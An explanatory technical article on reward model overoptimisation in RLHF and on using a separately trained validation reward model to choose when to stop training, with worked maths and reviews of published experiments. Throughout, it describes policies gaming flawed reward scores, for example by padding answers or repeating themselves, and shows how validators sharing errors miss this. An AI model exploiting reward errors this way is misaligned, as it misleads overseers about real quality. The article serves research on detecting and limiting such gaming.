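# Using a held-out reward model to decide when to stop RL training, and how much preference data it takes

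## Why training against a learned reward needs a stopping point

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models towards qualities that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from their choices to score responses, and training then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly. The score is only an estimate of what people want. At first, responses improve as their scores rise. Past some point they often stop improving, and further training can make them worse while the scores keep rising. The score used in training is therefore a poor guide for deciding when to stop.

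One proposed remedy, borrowed from ordinary machine learning, is to set aside part of the human comparisons, train another scoring model on them, and use that model only to decide which version of the language model to keep. This leaves less data for the main scoring model, and how well it works depends on details of the training process.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF usually starts from a language model that developers have fine-tuned on good example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developers then collect preference data. Each item, called a comparison, consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response the judge preferred.

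A reward model turns these labels into scores. The standard way to train one rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and call the preferred response $y_c$ (chosen) and the other $y_r$ (rejected). The model sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

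Training then lowers the average, over all comparisons, of the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response is two points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13, a heavy penalty for a confident mistake.

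Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Developers commonly train it for only one pass through the comparisons, because repeated passes risk overfitting.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, and a raw score of 3 from one model cannot be compared with a raw score of 3 from another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each reward model's scores so that the policy averages zero before RL training. The gains since the start of training can then be compared.

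Next comes the reinforcement learning itself. The language model under training is called the policy. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, write the usual objective as

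$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that the current policy writes, of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. At 10 nats, the policy's typical response has become about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) likelier than it was at the start. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drift. A large $\beta$ leaves improvement unused and a small one leaves room for trouble, and nothing in the penalty measures whether the responses are any good.

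Developers save copies of the policy at intervals during the run, called checkpoints. Choosing a stopping point after the run means choosing one of these checkpoints.

RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. The introduction to Lambert's RLHF Book lists it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking correctness in domains such as mathematics. The question of when to stop arises most naturally when no such check exists and the reward has to be learned.

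### When the score and the quality come apart

The training reward model is the one the policy trains against, and its score is the proxy reward. The proxy stands in for the gold reward, which is whatever counts as true quality. In real training, the gold reward is people's own judgement of the responses. In synthetic experiments, it is the score of a large, fixed reward model, which also labels the comparisons. Researchers use a model for this because it can score every response at almost no cost.

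Overoptimisation is optimisation that keeps raising the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the learned score almost always improves, while true quality improves at first and then often regresses. Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in a synthetic setting.

A reward model learns from a finite number of comparisons, so it has errors from the beginning. Zhang and colleagues point out that as the policy trains, it writes responses unlike those in the comparisons, and the reward model's scores for unfamiliar text are less reliable. A strong optimiser will tend to find responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. Lambert gives two examples: long, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping anybody, and repetition of rare tokens (the word fragments that a language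 model reads and writes) that happen to raise the score.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated alternating between retraining the reward model on fresh data and retraining the policy. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

The same thing can happen without any training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged starting model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Raising $n$ applies more optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues compute the resulting KL divergence from a formula,

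$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 0 nats for $n=1$, about 1.8 for $n=16$ and about 5.9 for $n=1000$. Here the stopping question becomes how large to make $n$. The method is convenient for experiments because it isolates the effect of selecting on a flawed score. Its KL values do not carry over to reinforcement learning, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses up far more KL divergence, both in improving the policy and in overoptimising it, so an identical number of nats does not mean an identical amount of optimisation.

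### Early stopping, and what changes in RLHF

Early stopping is an old solution to a related problem in supervised learning. A network trained for too long on labelled examples starts to fit their noise, and its predictions on new examples get worse. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) describes the common practice of splitting the data into a training set and a smaller validation set, which is used to estimate performance on new data as training proceeds. Training stops when the validation loss stops falling. *GRADSTOP* (2025) notes that the held-out examples are then unavailable for training. Both papers propose stopping rules based on the gradients that training already computes, so that no examples need to be held out.

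In supervised learning, the same labelled validation examples can be used throughout training, but in RLHF each checkpoint generates new responses that nobody has labelled. One could pay people to compare responses from every checkpoint. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for held-out human judgements of the final system, along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Repeating such evaluations throughout a run is expensive, so the proposal replaces the validation set with a validation model.

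Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised policy may do well on new prompts by the measure it trained on, but "the metric itself was never quite right". A second reward model built from the same kind of data would be wrong in the same way, so it could not detect this problem. It has some chance of exposing another source of error in RLHF that Lambert lists, the first reward model's overfitting to its particular comparisons.

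### The procedure

With these parts in place, the safeguard runs as follows.

1. Split the available comparisons into two sets, with no comparison in both and preferably no prompt in both either.
2. Train one reward model on each set. One becomes the training reward model, the other the validation reward model.
3. Optimise the policy against the training reward model alone, and save checkpoints along the way.
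4. Have every checkpoint respond to the same held-out prompts, score the responses with the validation reward model, and take the average.
5. Keep the checkpoint with the highest average.

A natural measure of success is the stopping loss, which is the gold reward of the best checkpoint in a run minus the gold reward of the checkpoint chosen. A low stopping loss doesn't show that holding out preference data was worthwhile. Holding out data leaves fewer comparisons to train the reward model used in RL, so even the best checkpoint in the run may be worse than one from a run that used all the data to train its reward model.

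A comment on the forum LessWrong proposed measuring this trade-off. In December 2022 LawrenceC posted a critical summary of shard theory, a research programme on how training signals shape the values of a learning system. In the discussion underneath, one commenter argued that stopping when a second proxy is high still selects for the sum of the two proxies, which would make early stopping a disguised form of training on both. Another disagreed. No gradients flow from the stopping criterion back into the policy, so nothing pushes the policy towards satisfying it. The same commenter added that choosing among, say, 12 training runs selects too weakly to matter. (Twelve options allow at most $\log_2 12$, or about 3.6, bits of selection.)

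The second commenter has the stronger argument, at least for a single run with a modest number of checkpoints. The first is still partly right, because keeping the checkpoint with the highest validation score also favours checkpoints whose scores are too high by luck. This effect grows if developers use the same validator to choose among hundreds of runs and settings.

A reply to this exchange proposed an experiment to test the dispute. A gold reward model stands in for human preference and provides a limited number of labels. The experimenter trains two reward models on different samples of those labels, one for training and one for early stopping, and looks for the way of using the labels that yields the most gold reward. The comment also suggested deliberately making the early-stopping model different from the training reward model. Its data could include a different mix of cases (distribution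 shift), altered copies of existing items (augmentation), changes designed to cause errors (adversarial perturbations), or comparisons chosen or built because reward models tend to get them wrong (a challenge set).

### Three things called validation

The word "validation" causes a good deal of confusion here, since researchers apply it to three different measurements.

Scoring the policy's responses to new prompts with the training reward model tests whether the policy's gains extend beyond the prompts it trained on. It does not test the reward model, whose errors carry over to the new prompts too.

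One can also test the training reward model on comparisons held back from its training data, and count how often it ranks the preferred response higher. Gao and colleagues hold back 10% of their 100,000 synthetic comparisons to compute a validation loss. The result is useful for choosing a reward model but not for choosing a checkpoint from the RL run. Neither the reward model nor the held-back comparisons change during the run, so the result is the same for every checkpoint.

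The safeguard needs a separately trained validation reward model to score the policy's current outputs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half to train two reward models, one for training the policy and one for validation.

An invented example shows how the scores from the training and validation reward models can diverge. Suppose that some responses end with a paragraph repeating what they have just said, and that readers mildly dislike this, so that a response with the repetition wins 40% of the time, other things being equal. In Bradley-Terry terms, the repetition is worth $\log(0.4/0.6)$, or about −0.4 points. The training reward model learns from 10,000 comparisons, but in only 20 of them does exactly one response have the repetition. By luck, that response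 wins 14 of the 20. The chance of it winning at least 14 is less than 1%, but responses have thousands of features, and some of them will be this lucky. The training reward model therefore values the repetition at $\log(14/6)$, or about +0.85. In the separate comparisons used to train the validation reward model, the response with the repetition wins 8 of 20, so that model learns the correct value of about −0.4. Assume that both models score everything else correctly.

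The policy first learns to answer better, and later learns to repeat itself every time:

| | Start | Middle of the run | End of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that end in repetition | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Training reward model, training prompts | 0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Training reward model, new prompts | 0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Training reward model, accuracy on held-out comparisons | 72% | 72% | 72% |
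| Validation reward model, new prompts | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Scores on new prompts look excellent because the policy repeats itself there too. Held-out accuracy also looks fine, because the two responses differ in repetition in only about two of every thousand comparisons, and getting all of those wrong would lower accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Only the validation reward model's score falls between the middle and the end of the run, and choosing a checkpoint by that score gives the right one.

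The safeguard works in this example because the error came from chance in one sample. Suppose instead that the people who label the data like a closing repetition, perhaps because it looks thorough, but the people who later use the system do not. Responses with the repetition then tend to win in both sets of comparisons, so both reward models learn to score it higher. The validation score rises to 2.0 along with the training score, and the procedure keeps the last checkpoint.

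## What theory says a held-out reward model can detect

In the repetition example, the validation score revealed an error caused by chance in one sample, but not one caused by the labellers' own taste. Real reward models have both kinds of error. Writing them as separate terms makes it possible to work out how much of each the validation score can detect.

### Dividing up a rise in the proxy

Let $G$ be the gold reward of a response, $T$ its score from the training reward model and $V$ its score from the validation reward model. Then

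$$T = G + S + E_T, \qquad V = G + S + E_V.$$

Here $S$ is the shared error, which is the same in both models. $E_T$ and $E_V$ are the independent errors, which come from each model's own sample of comparisons and random seed.

Lambert's lecture slides, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, list two sources of reward-model error that fit this split fairly well. Estimation error arises when a reward model overfits its training set, so it belongs mostly in $E_T$ and $E_V$. Approximation error arises because a reward model cannot fit people's preferences perfectly. Two models of the same design tend to share this error, so most of it belongs in $S$. $S$ also includes any preference that labellers have but users lack.

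Suppose that $G$, $S$, $E_T$ and $E_V$ vary independently across responses, each with a normal distribution and a mean of zero. Now select responses for a high training score until the average of $T$ has risen by $c$. Gao and colleagues prove an identity that gives the real part of this gain. When independent normal terms add up to a high total, each term's expected contribution is proportional to its variance:

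$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid T=c] = c\,\frac{v_G}{v_G+v_S+v_E}.$$

The same formula holds for $S$ and $E_T$, with their own variances on top. The validation model's independent error played no part in the selection, so its average stays at zero. The validation score therefore rises by

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid T=c] = c\,\frac{v_G+v_S}{v_G+v_S+v_E}.$$

Suppose gold reward has a variance of 1, while shared error and independent error each have a variance of 0.5. If the proxy score rises by 2, gold reward rises by 1 and each kind of error adds 0.5. The validation score rises by 1.5, because it includes the shared error but not the proxy's independent error. The gap of 0.5 between the two scores therefore measures only the independent error, and the 0.5 from shared error looks like real improvement.

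Nothing in the two scores shows how that 1.5 divides into quality and shared error. Three quite different situations produce identical readings:

| Variance of gold reward | Variance of shared error | Variance of independent error | Proxy gain | Validation gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

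Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this limit in general, without assuming normal distributions. For any set of judges and any scores, adding a quantity to a response's true quality and subtracting the same quantity from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged, so no calculation on the scores alone can determine which version is right. More judges of the same kind don't remove the error they share. If $J$ judges have equal error variances, averaging them leaves an error variance of $v_S + v_E/J$. With the numbers above, ten validators would cut the second term from 0.5 to 0.05 and leave the first at 0.5.

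Measuring shared error requires outside information, such as human judgements of the policy's own responses. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a single outside measure cannot be told apart from error common to all the judges, so it makes shared error seem larger than it is. They remedy this by using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge. The covariance between the judges' errors measured against one and their errors measured against the other is free of this noise.

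Shared error isn't always harmful, though. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a theoretical paper from April 2026, proves that some reward errors barely affect training and others help it, depending on the starting policy and how training updates it.

In the normal case, gold reward rises by half of any proxy gain, however large, so it never peaks and there is never a reason to stop. The validation score also keeps rising, so the procedure correctly keeps the last checkpoint. But the gap between the two reward models widens too, from 0.5 at a proxy gain of 2 to 1 at a proxy gain of 4. A developer who stopped because of this gap would lose real improvement, so a fall in the validation score is a better reason to stop.

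These two kinds of error slightly complicate Lambert's distinction between overfitting and overoptimisation. Shared error fits his account of overoptimisation, in which the measure itself is wrong. Independent error is a failure to generalise, but it is the reward model that fails. It fits chance patterns in its own sample, and the policy then exploits the result. Lambert's slides present the split-data experiment by Bai and colleagues as a measure of overoptimisation. Strictly, comparing two reward models trained on halves of one dataset measures only the effect of independent error. If shared error also inflates the proxy reward, the true gap between proxy and gold reward is larger than the gap between the two models.

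### Where a peak comes from

Gold reward often does peak in practice, so some part of the normal model must be wrong. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a run trained on medical rubrics reached its best gold score of 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assume that the reward's error is independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme errors are at least exponentially rare. They also assume that quality is light-tailed and has no upper limit. They prove that weakening the KL penalty then lets the best policy reach any level of gold reward. So gold reward can peak only if one of these assumptions fails, for example because errors are heavy-tailed or depend on quality.

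Heavy-tailed errors are extreme often enough that a policy can exploit them without changing much. Suppose one response in a million has an error of +1,000 points, and the policy learns to produce such responses 1% of the time. The average proxy reward rises by about 10 points, while gold reward barely moves. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, because the other 99% of responses are as they were before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy tails, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily low KL divergence, with no gain in quality. A cap on KL divergence therefore doesn't prevent this exploitation. A validation reward model would detect it, provided only the training reward model had the extreme errors, because the validation score would stay flat while the proxy reward rose.

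Tests of two open reward models suggest that such models don't usually have heavy-tailed errors. The tests covered 30,000 random sequences scored by each model, and 16,000 chat model responses scored by the larger one. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one of the tests on random text was ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards also found little to exploit. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward for 13 nats, too little for an optimiser to favour it. However, two reward models are a small sample, and a stronger search might have found sequences with higher rewards. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

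Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and quality explains the peaks that Gao and colleagues measured. One of their examples shows how little dependence is needed. Quality has a standard normal distribution. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality have a normal error with variance 4, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is unbiased, but a very high score nearly always comes from a response of near-average quality with a large positive error. Calculating from their numbers gives an average quality of about 0.74 for responses that score above 1, and only 0.34 for those that score above 3.

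In this case, a held-out reward model could detect the fall in gold reward even if it were also unreliable on middling responses, as long as its mistakes differed from the first model's. If its errors on those responses were independent of the first model's, its average score for the selected responses would fall from 0.74 to 0.34, just as gold reward does.

### A validator that shares part of the error

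In between lies the case where both reward models overrate some of the same things. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their synthetic experiments gives a way to put numbers on it. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, gold reward follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Gao and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as the linear part of the gold score. The proxy score climbs more steeply than that part, and they interpret the difference as the effect of the kind of noise in the normal model. They attribute most of the $\beta$ term to extremal Goodhart, named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In extremal Goodhart, the policy moves away from the responses in the comparisons, and patterns that held there stop holding. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may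 go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

The peak lies where the slope is zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, the peak is at $d^* \approx 10.3$, or about 106 nats, and gold reward there is about 3.09.

Now let the two reward models share some of the error behind the $\beta$ term, so that a fraction $s$ of the decline is missing from the validation score. That score follows the same curve with $(1-s)\beta$ in place of $\beta$, and it peaks too late:

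$$d_V = e^{\alpha/((1-s)\beta) - 1}, \qquad R(d_V) = d_V\Big(\beta - \frac{\alpha s}{1-s}\Big).$$

| Share of the decline missing ($s$) | KL at the chosen checkpoint | Validation score there | Gold reward there | Share of best gold reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 106 nats | 3.09 | 3.09 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 223 nats | 4.03 | 2.82 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 563 nats | 5.69 | 1.19 | 38% |
| 0.3 | about 1,850 nats | 9.04 | −5.53 | worse than the start |

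Gold reward at the chosen checkpoint falls to zero when $s = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is about 0.23 here, so a validator that detects more than three quarters of the decline can still pick a checkpoint worse than the untrained policy. The validation score at the chosen checkpoint rises as the gold reward there falls, so a high validation peak is not evidence of a good stopping point.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the constants are invented and a real validation score may not follow the same formula as gold reward. The length of a run also limits how far past the best checkpoint a poor validator's choice can be. If this run stopped at 200 nats, a validator with $s=0.2$ would keep the last checkpoint, which has about 94% of the best gold reward.

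On this curve, stopping at $e^u$ times the best $d$ keeps a fraction $e^u(1-u)$ of the maximum gold reward. A $d$ that is 10% too high or too low loses about half a percent. For larger errors, overshooting loses more than stopping short by the same factor. Half the best $d$ keeps 85% of the maximum, while double keeps only 61%. So if the validator may be unreliable, it is safer to stop somewhat before its peak.

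Shared error can also do harm by making the validation score rise too steeply. In the normal model, the validation score rose 1.5 times as fast as gold reward, which was harmless because gold reward had no peak. If the validation score here has the full $\beta$ of 0.3 but an $\alpha$ of 1.5, it peaks at $d \approx 55$, where gold reward is about −11. Overestimating $\alpha$ by only 30% would bring gold reward at the chosen checkpoint down to zero. The stopping point depends on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ in the validation score, so inflating both by the same factor does no harm.

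### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline without a second reward model. The rule instead requires an upper limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

In an environment with a finite number of states and actions, we can describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the dot product of this list with a list of rewards. We can therefore treat the policy's occupancy measure as a point that training moves in a direction that raises the proxy reward. The proxy and the true reward each have a direction in this space, and the angle between them measures how much the two rewards differ.

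At first, the policy can move straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward must rise too. Eventually the policy reaches a boundary, such as where an action's frequency is zero and can't fall further. It then moves along the boundary, at an angle to its original direction, so the proxy rises more slowly for each unit of movement. Some directions that are still allowed and raise the proxy may now lower the true reward.

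Suppose the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. A step at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy cannot lower the true reward as long as $\varphi + \theta$ is at most 90 degrees. The proxy's rate of gain is proportional to $\cos\varphi$, so the rule is to stop when that rate falls below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. This threshold is 50% of the maximum if $\theta$ is 30 degrees and 17% if $\theta$ is 10 degrees.

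The rule is also guaranteed to pick the checkpoint with the best worst case over all the true rewards within the angle $\theta$, provided the rate of proxy gain falls steadily during training. Without a steady fall, the rule may stop at a poor moment, but it still prevents the decline. The assumption about $\theta$ matters far more, because if the real angle is larger than assumed, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

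Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids, trees and random state networks. Without the rule, gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This never happened when they used the rule with the correct angle supplied. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule has to stop training as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

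For language models, the occupancy measure would have to cover every possible stretch of text. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating occupancy measures from samples, but note that this may be expensive and noisy. They also suggest estimating $\theta$ from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward.

Estimating $\theta$ from how much the training and validation reward models disagree can give too small an angle, because the models may share errors. The normal model illustrates this if we treat correlations between scores as cosines of angles (a loose analogy, since Karwowski and colleagues measure angles between rewards over policies). With variances of 1 for gold reward, 0.5 for shared error and 0.5 for each model's independent error, the two reward models have a correlation of 0.75. A developer who assumed no shared error would infer that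 each had a correlation of $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87, with gold reward, which corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees. The real correlation is 0.71 and the real angle is 45 degrees. The developer would let training continue until the proxy's rate of gain fell to 50% of the maximum, when the guarantee required stopping at 71%.

### Selecting on a score and training on it

The LessWrong commenters disagreed about whether stopping on a second reward model amounts to training on it. Counting the bits learned from the held-out data helps settle this. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, name "checking a stopping condition" as one way analysts overfit to a holdout set. They also show that if everything an analyst learns from the held-out data fits into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ versions of what the analyst does next. The chance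 that the held-out data misleads a later step is then at most $2^k$ times what it would be with fresh data.

Choosing one of 60 checkpoints takes $\log_2 60$, or about 5.9 bits. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, turn such a count into a limit on bias. If each score has random error of size $\sigma$, the winning score overstates its true value by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

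on average, where $I$ is the mutual information, in nats, between the errors and the choice. It can't exceed the logarithm of the number of options, so for 60 checkpoints the ceiling is about $2.9\sigma$. If the errors are independent and normal, the actual figure is about $2.3\sigma$.

Training exerts far more pressure than this, because the training reward model scores every response the policy generates and each score feeds into an update. The count therefore supports the commenter who said that early stopping is not disguised training.

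However, low selection pressure only limits exploitation of the validation model's independent error. During training, the policy also learns to exploit errors that the validation model shares with the training reward model, because the training reward model rewards this. That happens before the validation model scores a checkpoint, so even if it only chose between two checkpoints, using a single bit, it could still prefer the worse one.

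Repeated runs add to the pressure by an amount that depends on how a developer uses them. If the developer plans 20 runs in advance and picks the best of their 1,200 checkpoints, the choice takes 10.2 bits, and the ceiling on the bias rises only to about $3.8\sigma$. If the developer instead looks at the best checkpoint of each run before choosing the settings for the next, the 20 choices take 5.9 bits each, or 118 bits in total, and the ceiling rises to $12.8\sigma$. Most tuning wouldn't come near that worst case, but a developer who studies the whole validation curve after each run takes in more than 5.9 bits each time. Afrin and Shihab prove that their limits on search still hold for step-by-step adaptation, but only if the validator's errors stay centred on zero given everything that came before. Tuning towards whatever the validator overrates breaks that condition.

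### Noise in the maximum, and reusing the holdout

Even in a single run, the highest validation score is partly luck, and some of that luck comes from the prompts. If scores vary by about 1 point from response to response, an average over 500 prompts has a standard error of 0.045, and the best of 60 such averages would be about 0.1 too high. The effect on the choice of checkpoint is usually smaller than this suggests. Every checkpoint responds to the same prompts, so an unusually easy set raises all the scores without changing their order. The curve is also flat near its peak, so picking a neighbouring checkpoint makes little difference.

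More prompts reduce this noise, but they don't reduce errors that the validation model learned from its own comparisons. If bullet points won too often in those comparisons by chance, the model will overrate them on every prompt. A larger set of comparisons would help, as would averaging several validation models trained on different samples.

Russo and Zou's limit on the bias in the reported score is zero when the checkpoint is chosen independently of the data used to estimate that score. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new prompts therefore removes the part of the bias that came from the prompts, and using new human judgements removes the part that came from the validator. A developer can also lower the limit by choosing with some randomness. Picking at random among the ten best of 60 checkpoints lowers it from $2.9\sigma$ to $1.9\sigma$, though the developer may then pick a worse checkpoint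 if one really was the best.

In *The reusable holdout*, published in *Science*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy for heavier reuse. They first show how badly ordinary reuse can go. They simulated a dataset with 10,000 attributes and random labels, so no classifier could truly be right more than half the time. An analyst used the holdout set to confirm which attributes correlated with the labels, built a classifier from 500 of them, and tested it on the same holdout set. The classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time.

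Their method, Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the holdout set only through an algorithm. For each quantity of interest, the algorithm compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training value, and the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout value with some random noise added. In the simulation, this stopped the overfitting. The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of disagreements stays below a limit that grows with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* gives a limit on questions for naive step-by-step reuse that grows only linearly with the size of the holdout set.

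The guarantee doesn't transfer directly to reward models, because it covers averages computed on the held-out examples themselves. Here, the held-out comparisons train a model, which then produces the score. Thresholdout also works best when disagreements are rare. In the normal model, the proxy score rises faster than the validation score throughout training, so nearly every question after the early checkpoints would produce a disagreement. Even a holdout set that could be reused indefinitely would only keep the validation score close to $G + S$, the sum of quality and shared error.

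## Experiments with a synthetic gold reward

Measuring stopping loss requires the gold reward of every checkpoint in a run, including those the stopping rule doesn't select. With human judges this soon becomes impractical. If one checkpoint's responses beat another's 52% of the time, even 2,500 comparisons would only just show the difference, because the standard error would be one percentage point. Comparing each of 60 checkpoints with the starting policy at this precision would take 150,000 judgements. A gold reward model can score all 60 using only the compute needed to run it, and it applies the same standard to every checkpoint.

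Using a gold model probably makes a validator look better than it would with human data. The same model labels the comparisons and scores the results, so the labels can't reflect a preference that is missing from the final scores. Human labels can, for example if labelers like responses that repeat themselves at the end and users don't. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their synthetic experiments is that they leave out this mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. The two reward models can still share errors when there are patterns that neither learns.

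### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as their gold model. They used it to score pairs of responses and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons without label noise. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO.

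Gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, but along different curves. For reinforcement learning it followed the logarithmic formula from the previous section. For best-of-n sampling, with $d$ again the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

a parabola that peaks at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$. Gold reward there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, exactly half of what the linear term alone would give. The best-of-n formula passed a demanding test. Gao and colleagues settled on it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and then found that it still held at $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support, because they chose it with all of their data in view.

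These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, gold reward can vary erratically. For example, one prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a small proxy with 12 million parameters scored the responses. Of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. A validation reward model's scores would vary just as much on a single prompt.

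With larger proxies, gold reward peaked later and higher. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ stayed the same for every proxy size and $\beta$ shrank as proxies grew. The position of the peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. With the invented constants from the previous section, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, gold reward peaks at 106 nats. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 moves the peak to about 400 nats and raises the peak gold reward from 3.1 to 5.0. A KL limit that suits one reward model may therefore be badly wrong for another, which is a reason to prefer a stopping rule based on measurements from the run itself.

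Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but the two had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, and their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If that held generally, a developer could save compute by using a small policy to find the stopping point for a large one, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

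### Too little data to learn from

Proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Repeating comparisons therefore helped much less than adding new ones. Above this threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies didn't need much less data to reach the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results contradicted this.

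When preference data is split to train two reward models, each part has to meet such a threshold. In this setup, splitting 3,000 comparisons in half would have produced two reward models that performed near chance, so there would have been nothing worth validating.

The figure of 2,000 probably doesn't carry over to current models. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-1.7B proxy on 3,000 comparisons, and it ranked about 80% of held-out pairs correctly, although they had made the task easier by dropping pairs with nearly equal gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits one smooth law to the peak gold gain of best-of-n sampling across datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

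### A penalty that acts like a stop

Most of the PPO runs by Gao and colleagues had no KL penalty. When they added one, the policy settled at some distance from its starting point, where its gold reward matched that of an unpenalised policy passing through the same distance. They describe the effect as "akin to early stopping". The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold reward, so it widened the gap between the two.

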